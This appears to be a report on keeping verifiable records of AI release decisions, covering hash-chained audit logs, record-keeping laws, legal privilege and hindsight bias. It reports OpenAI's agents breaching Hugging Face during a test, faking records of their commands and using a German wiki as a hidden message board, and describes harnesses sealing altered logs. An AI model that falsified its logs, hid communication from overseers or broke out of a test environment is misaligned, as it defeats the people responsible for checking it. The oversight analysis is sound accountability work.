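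A decision may rest on many documents, and a reviewer may see only one of them. A Merkle tree combines the hashes of all the documents into a single hash, called the root, which the company publishes. For eight documents, A to H, a computer hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs (A with B, C with D, and so on), and keeps hashing the new results in pairs until one hash is left.

To prove that C was among the eight documents, the company hands over C and the hashes for D, the pair AB and the group EFGH. The reviewer hashes C, combines the result with D's hash, then with AB's, then with EFGH's, and checks that the final result matches the published root. The reviewer does not see the other seven documents. For a million documents, the company would supply only 20 hashes. But the proof shows only that C was in the tree, so the company could still have left out a ninth document.

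A company can save money by publishing one root for a batch of records. Brömme points out that batching also reveals less about the company's activity but dates each record less precisely. Daily batches would be too coarse for a day like 7 July, when OpenAI's restart took place.

### An audit trail that includes approvals

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) combines several of these techniques in a design for organisations that build or use language models. Engineering tools already record the data and settings of a training run, but they often omit who approved a change and why. In one of the paper's invented cases, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank has to search emails, configuration files and several tracking systems to find out which version was running and who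 had approved it.

The design has three layers:

- The capture layer collects entries from software and from people. Small programs write an entry when, for example, a training run ends or a new version goes live. People write entries for approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a usual control) and attestations (formal statements, such as that an evaluation is complete). Each of these names the person responsible and gives their reasons, the scope of the decision and any conditions.
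- The storage layer adds every entry to one chained log.
- The use layer lets a reviewer check the chain and pick out the entries for one model in order of time.

Recording approvals and technical events in the same sequence is the most useful part for judging a decision, because it shows reviewers whether a model went live before or after someone approved it. An organisation could also require an approval entry before any deployment. Organisations that will not share their logs can instead exchange signed references, with hashes and a few harmless details, so that an auditor can trace a model from its developer to the bank that uses it.

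Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source program to show that the design is practical. Each entry's SHA-256 hash covers its contents and the previous hash, the chain starts from the word "GENESIS", and a checking function reports the first mismatch. They write that replaying the chain lets auditors confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but the Larkfield example shows that someone able to rewrite the whole file can produce a new chain that passes. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, makes the same point about any chain without an independent checkpoint. Ojewale and colleagues mention outside timestamping as a way to strengthen the log, and a company should treat it as a requirement.

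Ojewale and colleagues have not tested the design with working auditors and leave user studies to future research. They also warn that a log records the order of events but not what caused them, and that employers could misuse it to monitor their staff.

### Four hard cases

A hash chain with an outside timestamp exposes any later change to the records, but it cannot show that they are complete or true. In each of these hypothetical cases at Larkfield, a reviewer who checked only the hashes would be misled.

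| Case | Property at risk | Result of checking the hashes | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder writes that nobody objected and seals the record at once | Fidelity | Passes | A second account from someone she does not control |
| Staff give 50 more customers access and nobody records the decision | Completeness | Passes | A list of expected records from a separate source |
| Calder seals one record that calls the risk low and another that calls it high, then produces only the first | Completeness | Passes for the record she produces | One numbered register, with its latest hash held outside |
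| Essery finds a counting error and corrects it honestly | Integrity, if he overwrites the original | Fails if he overwrites it, passes if he adds an entry | A new dated entry that refers to the old one |

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain would catch records that were already false when they were sealed. The tests used AI coding agents. The program that runs an agent, its harness, normally also writes the record of what the agent did. The researchers made one harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The harness's own hash chain passed all 28 false records because it had sealed them as the harness wrote them. A separate log of the messages between the harness and the model exposed all 28. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the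 framework.

Careful reading detected alterations less reliably than comparing records with a separate log. One AI model flagged 49% of 115 records that each contained one subtle alteration, but also 5% of the unaltered originals. Another caught 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority vote of three, caught 37%. In a later test of 66 altered and 84 unaltered records, under rules Dai and colleagues had fixed in advance, a mechanical comparison with the separate log found 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms. Each task took at most seven minutes, so longer runs might be harder to check.

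The second log can also fail to reveal a false record. When a harness gave the model the same false information that it wrote in the record, the log of their messages contained it too. A log of the programs run on the computer still showed the failed test in all 11 runs that had one, which exposed the false record. An AI system may corrupt any log it can write to, so another system must keep the log.

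When people make the decision, another person can provide the second account. If Essery enters his objection in the register himself, any claim by Calder that nobody objected would contradict an entry she did not write. Such an entry would also have exposed the rewritten dissent in Brandes's experiment.

**Records that were never made.** Numbering the entries reveals when someone has removed one, but not when someone failed to write one. Brömme suggests calculating the share of events requiring a record that have one. If Larkfield's access system shows 12 changes in three months and the register has records for 11, coverage is 92%, and the reviewer knows which change to ask about. The total must come from a source other than the register, because counting only the changes in the register would give 11 out of 11, or full coverage.

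Such gaps can occur without dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply in which the model requests several actions at once, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found missing requests in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model, although every record looked complete.

Calder's two contradictory records can both have genuine hashes and timestamps from the same day, so a reviewer who sees one record can't tell from its seal that the other exists. If both are in one chained register, the reviewer can ask for the document behind every hash, and a refusal to produce one is a finding. Calder could have sealed the second record privately so that she could choose later which one to use. The company can remove the benefit of doing this by deciding in advance that only records in the register count as official.

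Suppose that on 10 May Essery discovers that his testers got harmful help 7 times, not 6. If he overwrites the original entry, a hash check cannot distinguish his correction from a falsification. He should keep the original, which shows what Calder knew when she signed, and add an entry with the new figure and the reason for the change. Engineers do the same when they supersede an architecture decision record.

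### Which claims a log can settle

Companies tend to make broad claims about their processes, and a log can rarely settle such claims. Zhao proposes that anyone making a claim about an AI agent should specify four things before a check begins: the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict can be that the records support the claim, contradict it, or are not enough to decide it.

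Zhao invents a firm that says a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. The firm's policy requires an approval on a separate server for each email with an attachment. One such email has only a confirmation in the agent's own chat window. If the server's log is complete and contains no approval, that email alone contradicts the claim. For another email, the firm has lost the part of the server's log that might have contained the approval. The right verdict for that email is "undecidable", because a missing record does not prove that there was no approval.

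Supporting the claim is much harder, because the firm has to rule out emails that nobody logged. Zhao proves this by comparing two histories. In one, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The agent's log is identical in both histories, so any rule based only on this log must give the same verdict for both, and "supported" would be wrong in one of them. Hashes and signatures do not help, because they are identical too. A mail gateway outside the agent's control would record the extra email, so its records would differ between the two histories.

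The proof assumes that the outside record is accurate, but real gateways lose data or miss messages that take another route. Zhao has not tested the method on a real agent.

The method also works for decisions. Larkfield might claim that Calder answered every objection to the release of Wren 3 that staff emailed to her between 26 April and 16:10 on 30 April 2027. The mail server would supply the objections and replies, and the rule would require a reply to each objection before she signed. A complete server log that met this rule would support the claim. One unanswered objection would contradict it, and if the reviewer found none, a gap in the log would leave it undecided. Even a complete log could not show that Calder had understood the objections, or that nobody had raised another one in person.

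## What developers must keep, and who can demand it

Sealing a record helps a reviewer only if the company keeps the record and cannot refuse to show it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed rules on what the largest AI developers must write down. Shareholders, injured customers, attorneys general and members of Congress can ask for other records, though some of them cannot force a company to provide them.

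### What the rules require

The European rules consist of the AI Act and a voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The three state laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

| Rules | What the developer must record | How long it must keep it | Who may see it | Does it reach a model used only inside the company? |
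|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable against these developers since 2 August 2026 | Technical documentation, including tests and results, and serious incidents | A foreign developer's EU representative keeps the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Unsettled |
| Safety chapter of the EU code | Reasons for proceeding, key decisions about risk, details of tests and safeguards | Ten years after the model goes on the market for tests and safeguards, five years for incident data | The AI Office, with summaries for the public where needed | It covers development before a release, but a model never meant for release is a doubtful case |
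| California SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | A safety framework, a report at each release, summaries of risks from internal use, critical incidents | Five years for anything redacted from a published document | The public, with summaries and incident reports going to the state's emergency office in confidence | Yes, through the summaries |
| New York RAISE Act as amended, in force from 1 January 2027 | A report at each release, a disclosure statement, safety incidents | The developer renews the disclosure statement every two years | The public and a state office | Yes, if the developer builds or runs it partly in New York |
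| Illinois SB 315, in force from 1 January 2027 | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | The full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years | The public, the state's emergency agency, the attorney general and the auditor | Yes, through the summaries |

The code comes closest to requiring a decision record. OpenAI has signed all of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). By the time a model goes on the market, a signatory must give the AI Office a report that includes its reasons for proceeding. In the report, the signatory must justify accepting the remaining risks, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it made the decision, including whether outsiders' views informed it. Signatories must also keep track of their key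 decisions about risk, although they may keep this information in different places until the AI Office asks for it. A company could meet these requirements by describing its procedure, without naming the person who decided or listing what that person had read.

The state laws rely more on publication. The opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025) present greater transparency as a way to advance accountability, but its five-year rule requires developers to keep only the text redacted from published reports, not the test files, emails or minutes behind them. Developers have a separate reason to keep those records. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill's ban on false or misleading statements came to exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that was wrong about a model will need records from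 the time to show what it believed and why.

New York's first version was stricter. It would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep those records for the life of the model plus five years. In 2026 the New York State Legislature repealed that text and replaced it with a new article, so developers should check their retention schedules against the new article, not commentary from 2025.

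Illinois adds a yearly audit by an outside auditor, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as having no counterpart in California or New York. The auditor sees unredacted material, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, a developer that materially changes its framework must also publish its justification within 30 days. This gives later reviewers a dated record of why the rules changed, which is often harder to find than the reasons for applying them.

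### Deadlines that run from awareness

The laws also set deadlines for reporting incidents. To tell whether a developer met them, a reviewer needs a record of when the developer learned of each incident. California allows 15 days from discovery. Illinois allows 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), and New York does too.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires a report "without undue delay". The code sets the deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, attributes the two-day and 15-day limits to the article, but they come from the code. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If the code covered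 the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's five days would have started on 20 July, when its staff connected their own agents with the breach, rather than on 11 July, when the breach began. A company that is slow to notice its model's involvement therefore gets a later deadline, unless the regulator can show that someone there knew earlier.

It is less clear whether the attack was a reportable incident in California. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws would not cover such events. He may be right, but SB 53 leaves more room for argument than he suggests. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. But the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk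 of catastrophe. Investigators found that some of OpenAI's agents had faked records of their commands. ExploitGym tested whether models could hack, not whether they would deceive their monitors, so OpenAI could not easily rely on the exception for tests. It could still dispute that the deception raised the risk of catastrophe.

### Models that never leave the company

The main cause of the July incident was a research model that OpenAI says it never put on the market. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research before release. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, adds that duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the next sentence of the recital says that models posing systemic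 risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so either side could cite it. The Next Web calls it unsettled whether the Act covers OpenAI's research model. The test also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, so the Act might cover part of the incident even if it does not cover the research model.

California and Illinois directly regulate internal use. Large developers must regularly send a state emergency agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. In California, they must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Developers choose how to carry out the assessments they summarize. It is also debatable whether testing a model counts as using it.

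Whether New York's requirements apply to a developer depends partly on location. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in the state without a current disclosure statement. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* describes the scope of the whole law in similar terms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes it more narrowly, as covering developers who make their models available in New York. The difference would matter for an internal model that runs on computers in Texas and is used by two engineers in Manhattan.

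The longest retention periods run from the day a model goes on the market, or last as long as the developer deploys it, so they never start for a model that isn't released. If Ruth Calder had kept Larkfield's Wren 3 inside the company instead of releasing it to 140 customers, no rule in the table would clearly have required her to keep a record of her reasons for ten years. Decisions to hold a model back already leave less evidence than decisions to release one, and the law does little to correct this.

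### What courts infer from silent minutes

Shareholders have been more successful than regulators at using a missing record as evidence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main operating companies are Delaware corporations, and Delaware lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect a company's books before they sue. The plaintiffs in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the case about contaminated ice cream, used this right to get the board's minutes, which did not mention food safety. A court deciding whether to dismiss a case draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and here the court inferred from the omission that the board had made no effort to monitor food safety.

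The state's business court reasoned the same way in 2021, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the more than 630,000 pages Boeing handed over contained no sign that the full board regularly discussed it before the first crash. Records of such discussions would have helped Boeing's case, so the court inferred that the discussions had not taken place. The court also found it plausible that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and no court decided whether the directors were liable.

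An inference at this stage is a reason to let the case continue. A board may have discussed safety for an hour while its secretary wrote down only the vote. Adding "the board discussed safety" to every set of minutes would be easy, but it would record a topic without showing what the directors knew. An AI company's minutes would be far stronger evidence, for or against the directors, if they named the report the directors had read and the question they asked its author.

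In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. They can now ordinarily get a defined list of formal documents, including board and committee minutes and the materials given to directors in connection with actions they took. To get other specific records, such as executives' emails, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary. But if a company has no minutes, the court may order it to produce whatever serves the same function, which may include emails. A board that keeps proper minutes therefore has a good chance of avoiding an inspection of its emails.

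The change makes the formal file more important and probably makes gaps in it harder to interpret. Boeing's shareholders could point out that a very large set of documents contained no record of the relevant discussion. A shareholder who receives 40 pages of minutes cannot be as confident that a discussion never happened, because the company no longer has to produce the informal records that might mention it. An inspection of OpenAI's board papers would also be unlikely to turn up the on-call staff's advice of 27 June, unless somebody had sent it to the directors. If a suit survives dismissal, the ordinary rules for exchanging evidence apply and shareholders can seek the emails again.

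### What anyone could have known

Under the EU's new product liability directive, a manufacturer is liable when a defect in its product injures someone, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on sale or while the manufacturer still controlled it. Member states may remove this defence.

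The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. Suppose Wren 3 deletes a private person's family photographs because of an obscure flaw. If a researcher in Seoul had published a way to find such flaws a month before the release, the defence would fail even if nobody at Larkfield had read the paper. If Larkfield's own testers had found the flaw, their results would show that it was discoverable. A file with no trace of the flaw would prove only that Larkfield did not know about it, which is not enough, so a manager gains nothing under this rule by avoiding incident tickets.

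To use the defence, Larkfield would need evidence about the wider field, such as dated searches of the research literature and reports from outside testers who had looked for this kind of flaw and not found it. It would also have to keep collecting that evidence after the release. Wren 3 arguably stays under Larkfield's control as long as Larkfield can update it, so a discovery of the flaw two years later could count against the defence.

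A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Only individuals can use the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. It also probably would not cover a model that OpenAI never supplied to anyone.

### The demands made of OpenAI

The Hugging Face breach shows what outsiders demand when they suspect that a company knew more than it has published. Most of these demands came within ten weeks of OpenAI's first disclosure on 21 July.

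| Demand | Date in 2026 | Could the sender compel an answer? | What it asked about knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation letter from 15 attorneys general | 3 August | Not by letter, but it warned of penalties for losing evidence | Everything on OpenAI's "discovery or awareness" of the breach, and earlier concerns about safeguards |
| Letter from 29 members of the House | 10 August | No | When OpenAI first learned of the breach, who had warned it, who had classified the models and when |
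| Alabama subpoena | By 24 August | Yes, subject to challenge in court | Who was involved, and who had raised concerns about any model test |
| Letter from Senator Josh Hawley | 9 September | Not by letter | How OpenAI handled rogue behaviour, in 16 questions |
| Letter from Senator Richard Blumenthal | 9 September | No | When the Safety and Security Committee learned of the breaches |
| California subpoena | By 30 September | Yes, subject to challenge in court | The breach and other incidents and risks |
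| Federal Trade Commission demand | October | Yes, subject to challenge | Documents on safety incidents and safeguards |

In the letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and 14 other states asked OpenAI to keep 11 categories of material. They did not ask to see it. Under American law, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, and destroying it after that is spoliation, which a court can punish. After 3 August, OpenAI could hardly claim that it did not expect a lawsuit. The duty may have begun earlier, perhaps on 20 July, depending on what its lawyers expected and when. OpenAI's staff probably did not expect a lawsuit when they rebuilt Artifactory at the start of July and wiped the agents' message board.

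Alabama went further and subpoenaed OpenAI, as *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (Gold, 2026) reported on 24 August. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Robertson, 2026) makes 16 requests, and its definitions are unusually careful about who knew what. To identify a communication, OpenAI must name its author, its recipients and anyone who later "came to know of the content". Every draft that differs from the final version counts as a separate document, which matters if someone softened a warning before it reached senior managers. The subpoena refers to OpenAI's blog post as it stood on 6 August, so later edits cannot change what a request means.

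If OpenAI has destroyed a document, it must describe the contents, name the author and recipients, and say who destroyed it, when and why. If it withholds one as legally privileged, it must give the date, author, recipients and a short description of the subject. Suppose OpenAI withheld a privileged memo of 28 June to an executive about agents reaching the internet. Alabama could not read the memo, but it would have good evidence that someone had sent the executive information on that subject before the restart of 7 July.

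Under the preservation letter, OpenAI must identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. Investigators need those names to find witnesses, but the request could do harm because somebody at OpenAI has to compile the list, and managers may see it. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues wanted an outside supervisor to hold the names of people who give warnings. The letter did at least ask OpenAI to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

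### What OpenAI answered

The House members wanted OpenAI to publish its logs and answer 23 questions by 24 August. Several of the questions match the fields of a decision record: how OpenAI had classified each model under its Preparedness Framework, the level assigned, the date, who made the classification, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

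OpenAI replied on 31 August, according to Casar (2026), a Democrat from Texas. (The Next Web dates the reply 2 September, the day Casar answered it.) The company referred the members to its conference talk, its blog post, technical reports and the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and said it was building automated shutdown systems. It did not release the logs. Casar listed nine matters he considered unanswered, including the classification of the models. In a footnote to its reply, OpenAI acknowledged earlier activities in May and June but did not describe or count them. Casar complained that Anthropic had also withheld its logs and had not fully answered most of the questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

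A company can have a good reason to withhold raw logs of a successful attack, since they may describe flaws that others have not yet fixed. That reason does not apply to the date someone classified a model or to that person's name. If OpenAI kept a proper record, someone could have looked up both in a few minutes.

Blumenthal (2026) asked when the Safety and Security Committee was informed and whether anyone had rejected its recommendations, with answers due on 24 September. A Delaware court would ask the same about a board. Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, alleged that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that the METR assessment he cited had not determined when OpenAI became aware. Hawley also complained that the company had redacted important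 details, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. An OpenAI spokesperson replied through the press to the senators who wrote that week, saying the company had conducted "an extensive investigation" and published a detailed report, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI responded to the subpoenas more warmly, at least in public. In CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, a spokesperson says the company looks forward to providing information to California's attorney general, has notified affected organisations and continues to review its models' activity. The FTC also subpoenaed Anthropic, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an Axios report that third parties would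 receive subpoenas later. Those later subpoenas could matter a great deal, because Hugging Face or a testing firm may hold its own copies of messages that OpenAI has lost or prefers not to produce.

In September, reporters learned that OpenAI's agents had also used a German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. OpenAI confirmed the episode but did not say what it had known or when, and argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such incidents. Unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. By Nolan's account, OpenAI denied that company lawyers had pressured them, which does not answer an accusation about executives. The European Commission then confirmed receiving a report about the wiki but would not say when it arrived. The Commission may therefore know whether OpenAI reported on time,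 but outsiders cannot check.

### Investigations run by lawyers

Companies often ask a lawyer to direct the investigation after a breach, partly because this can keep the results out of court. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. A related rule protects material people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so an engineer who saw agents reach the internet can be asked about it under oath even if they told only a lawyer.

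Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with cyber incidents, including lawyers, insurers and technical investigators, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, refused to give insurers or regulators anything in writing, and limited who in the company could read the findings, so that few of its own engineers learned what had gone wrong. Lawyers increasingly asked for no final report at all. Interviews cannot measure how common each practice is, and people who work on breaches mostly see the bad ones. But the accounts came from several professions with different interests, which makes them more credible.

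A 2020 ruling against Capital One helps explain the caution. A hacker had taken data on about 100 million Americans from the bank. Its law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate, and the bank argued that this made the report confidential. But Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work and had paid the initial fee from a budget for business expenses. It had also sent the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The federal court in Virginia decided that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even with no lawsuit in prospect, and ordered it to hand the report over.

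The ruling gave customers useful evidence, but it also gave other companies a perverse incentive to restrict such reports. A company that wants to prevent another breach should share the report widely, yet doing so counted against the bank. The safer course for a lawyer is to use a separate contract, limit the number of readers and put as little as possible in writing. That approach would be especially harmful at an AI developer, because the staff running the next test are the ones who most need the findings.

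### Messages that delete themselves

Some companies avoid the problem by keeping fewer records. For years, Google deleted one-to-one chats after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on. When it was sued over its app store, it let employees decide which chats were relevant and needed saving. In 2023 a federal judge in California, James Donato, found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve evidence and had meant to keep it from the other side. He told the jury in Epic Games' case that it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google. Epic won, though nobody can say how much that instruction contributed.

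Other judges criticised Google without punishing it. In 2024 Amit Mehta, who ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, wrote that he was "taken aback" by its efforts to avoid a paper trail. He imposed no sanction, because the missing chats would not have changed his findings. In a 2025 case about advertising technology, Leonie Brinkema also found enough evidence to rule against Google without a sanction, but she condemned its deletion of chats and its misuse of legal privilege. Staff had learned to claim privilege by copying lawyers into ordinary business emails and asking for advice they did not need.

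Companies may lawfully delete routine messages when no dispute is in prospect, and most chats are not worth keeping. The rulings penalise a company that keeps deleting after it should expect a lawsuit. A developer of frontier models might expect one at any moment after a serious incident, but by then a 24-hour timer will have deleted the conversations that preceded the incident. Under such a setting, chats about the 27 June decision not to stop OpenAI's test run would already have been disappearing on 28 June. A sensible rule would exempt from automatic deletion any channel in which staff discuss a release, a pause or a priority alert, whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit.

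### Should the law protect candid analysis?

The argument for protecting these records is that people will write down less of their honest analysis if plaintiffs can use it in court. An executive who believes that a risk is 31% might write "low", and the company will then make its next decision with worse information. American law already accepts this reasoning in some areas. Federal courts do not let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident to prove that the earlier design was negligent, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Since 2005, a federal statute has also privileged analyses of medical errors that hospitals prepare for specialist safety organisations.

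The documents that a company would most like to protect are often the only proof of what its leaders knew. Without the FDA statisticians' objections or the emails from OpenAI's two worried employees, outsiders would have to take the decision makers' word for what they had heard. Nobody has shown how much disclosure reduces candour. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), a university argued that professors would stop writing frank reviews of their colleagues if courts could read them. The Supreme Court refused to create a privilege. It doubted that the effect would be large and thought some reviewers might simply support their criticisms with better evidence. Companies also choose how to label their own documents, and staff can quickly learn to put a protected heading on unprotected business, as Google's did.

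The 2005 statute protects the later analysis but not the patient's original medical record, and a similar division could work for AI developers. Anything written before a decision, or put in front of the person making it, would stay open to courts and regulators. An analysis written afterwards to prevent a repeat could be protected from use in lawsuits, but only if the company disclosed the facts in it and sent a copy to a regulator. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods similarly propose separating confidentiality from legal advice for cyber incidents, so that companies no longer need to route technical work through lawyers to keep it private.

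Under that division, Larkfield could investigate a break-in candidly without giving the customer's lawyers a ready-made case against it. Those lawyers could still demand Calder's record of 30 April and the objection that Tom Essery, her head of testing, sent her two days earlier. Larkfield's lawyers would therefore still have a reason to suggest that Essery phone her next time, to avoid creating a written objection.

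## Judging a past decision without hindsight

Suppose a customer uses Larkfield's model Wren 3 in a break-in, and a reviewer who knows this obtains both Ruth Calder's record of the release and Tom Essery's objection. Essery's estimate of 8% now looks like foresight and Calder's 3% looks like complacency, although neither document has changed. Psychologists have measured how strongly knowing an outcome affects such judgments, and how poorly people do when they try to ignore it.

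### What knowing the outcome does to a judgment

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in a medical journal in 2003, describes three experiments on hindsight bias. In the first, about 370 students at two Israeli universities read short accounts of real but obscure events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes without knowing which had occurred. Four other groups read the same text with a final sentence added that presented one of the outcomes as true. For three of those four groups, the sentence was false.

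Students without the extra sentence gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Reading the outcome made it seem more likely in all 24 comparisons Fischhoff made across the different events, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The outcome also changed which facts students considered relevant. Students who believed the British had won gave a relevance rating of 5.8 out of 7 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. An old warning that happens to match an accident likewise looks more important to a reviewer than it did on the day it arrived.

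Some of the increase could be legitimate learning. If two of four balls drawn from an urn are blue and the fifth is blue too, blue balls are probably more common than they seemed after four. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still overestimated its probability by 9.2 points. In the third experiment, which comes closest to a reviewer's task, 94 students guessed what probability people who did not know the outcome had given. The students who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points too high.

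Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies in a meta-analysis and found an average hindsight bias of 0.39 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, someone who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than someone who doesn't about 61% of the time.

Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), found an effect of only 0.12 in 431 Brazilians. The other failure has a similar title and reports its main result in almost the same sentence, so both entries may describe the same data. Because the effect varies this much, a reviewer can't correct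 for hindsight by taking ten points off every estimate.

People misremember their own forecasts too. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) describes a study in which Israeli students estimated probabilities before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. They were given 15 possible events for each trip, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards, 116 of the students tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months.

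Other students, who had made no forecasts, reconstructed what they would have said and made much the same errors. Making a forecast had therefore not helped students remember it accurately. Calder should reread her record before she tells a reviewer what she thought in April.

### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias can occur even when everyone knows the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 American students 15 medical decisions to rate from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life, but killed 8% of patients. The students rated the choice 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70. The researchers asked eight of the students about this,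 and seven said that outcomes should not count, but those seven also showed the bias.

A later experiment used simple gambles, so nobody could suspect the decision maker of hiding medical information. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The result of the option he rejected also affected their ratings. If he took the $200, they rated him 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Similarly, an owner who pauses a model can expect a harsher judgment if a rival releases a comparable one without trouble.

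Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people online (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy their own earlier rating. The bias was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original study. It was still substantial (0.64) among people who said that outcomes should not affect the rating.

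The two biases can combine when someone has to assign blame. In Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), one group reviewed evidence at an imaginary hearing on whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Two other groups reviewed parallel evidence at an imaginary trial after the flood. Only 24% of the first group thought the city should hire bridge tenders for the coming winter, according to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*. In the trial groups, about 57% thought it should have hired them. The judge had warned one of the trial groups about hindsight, but the warning had no visible benefit. The difference between a hearing about spending and a trial about blame may explain part of the gap, but the trial groups also thought the flood had been more probable.

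Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a study of professional judges. Those who knew that harm had occurred thought they would have foreseen it far more clearly than judges without that knowledge actually did, and they were also more likely to find negligence.

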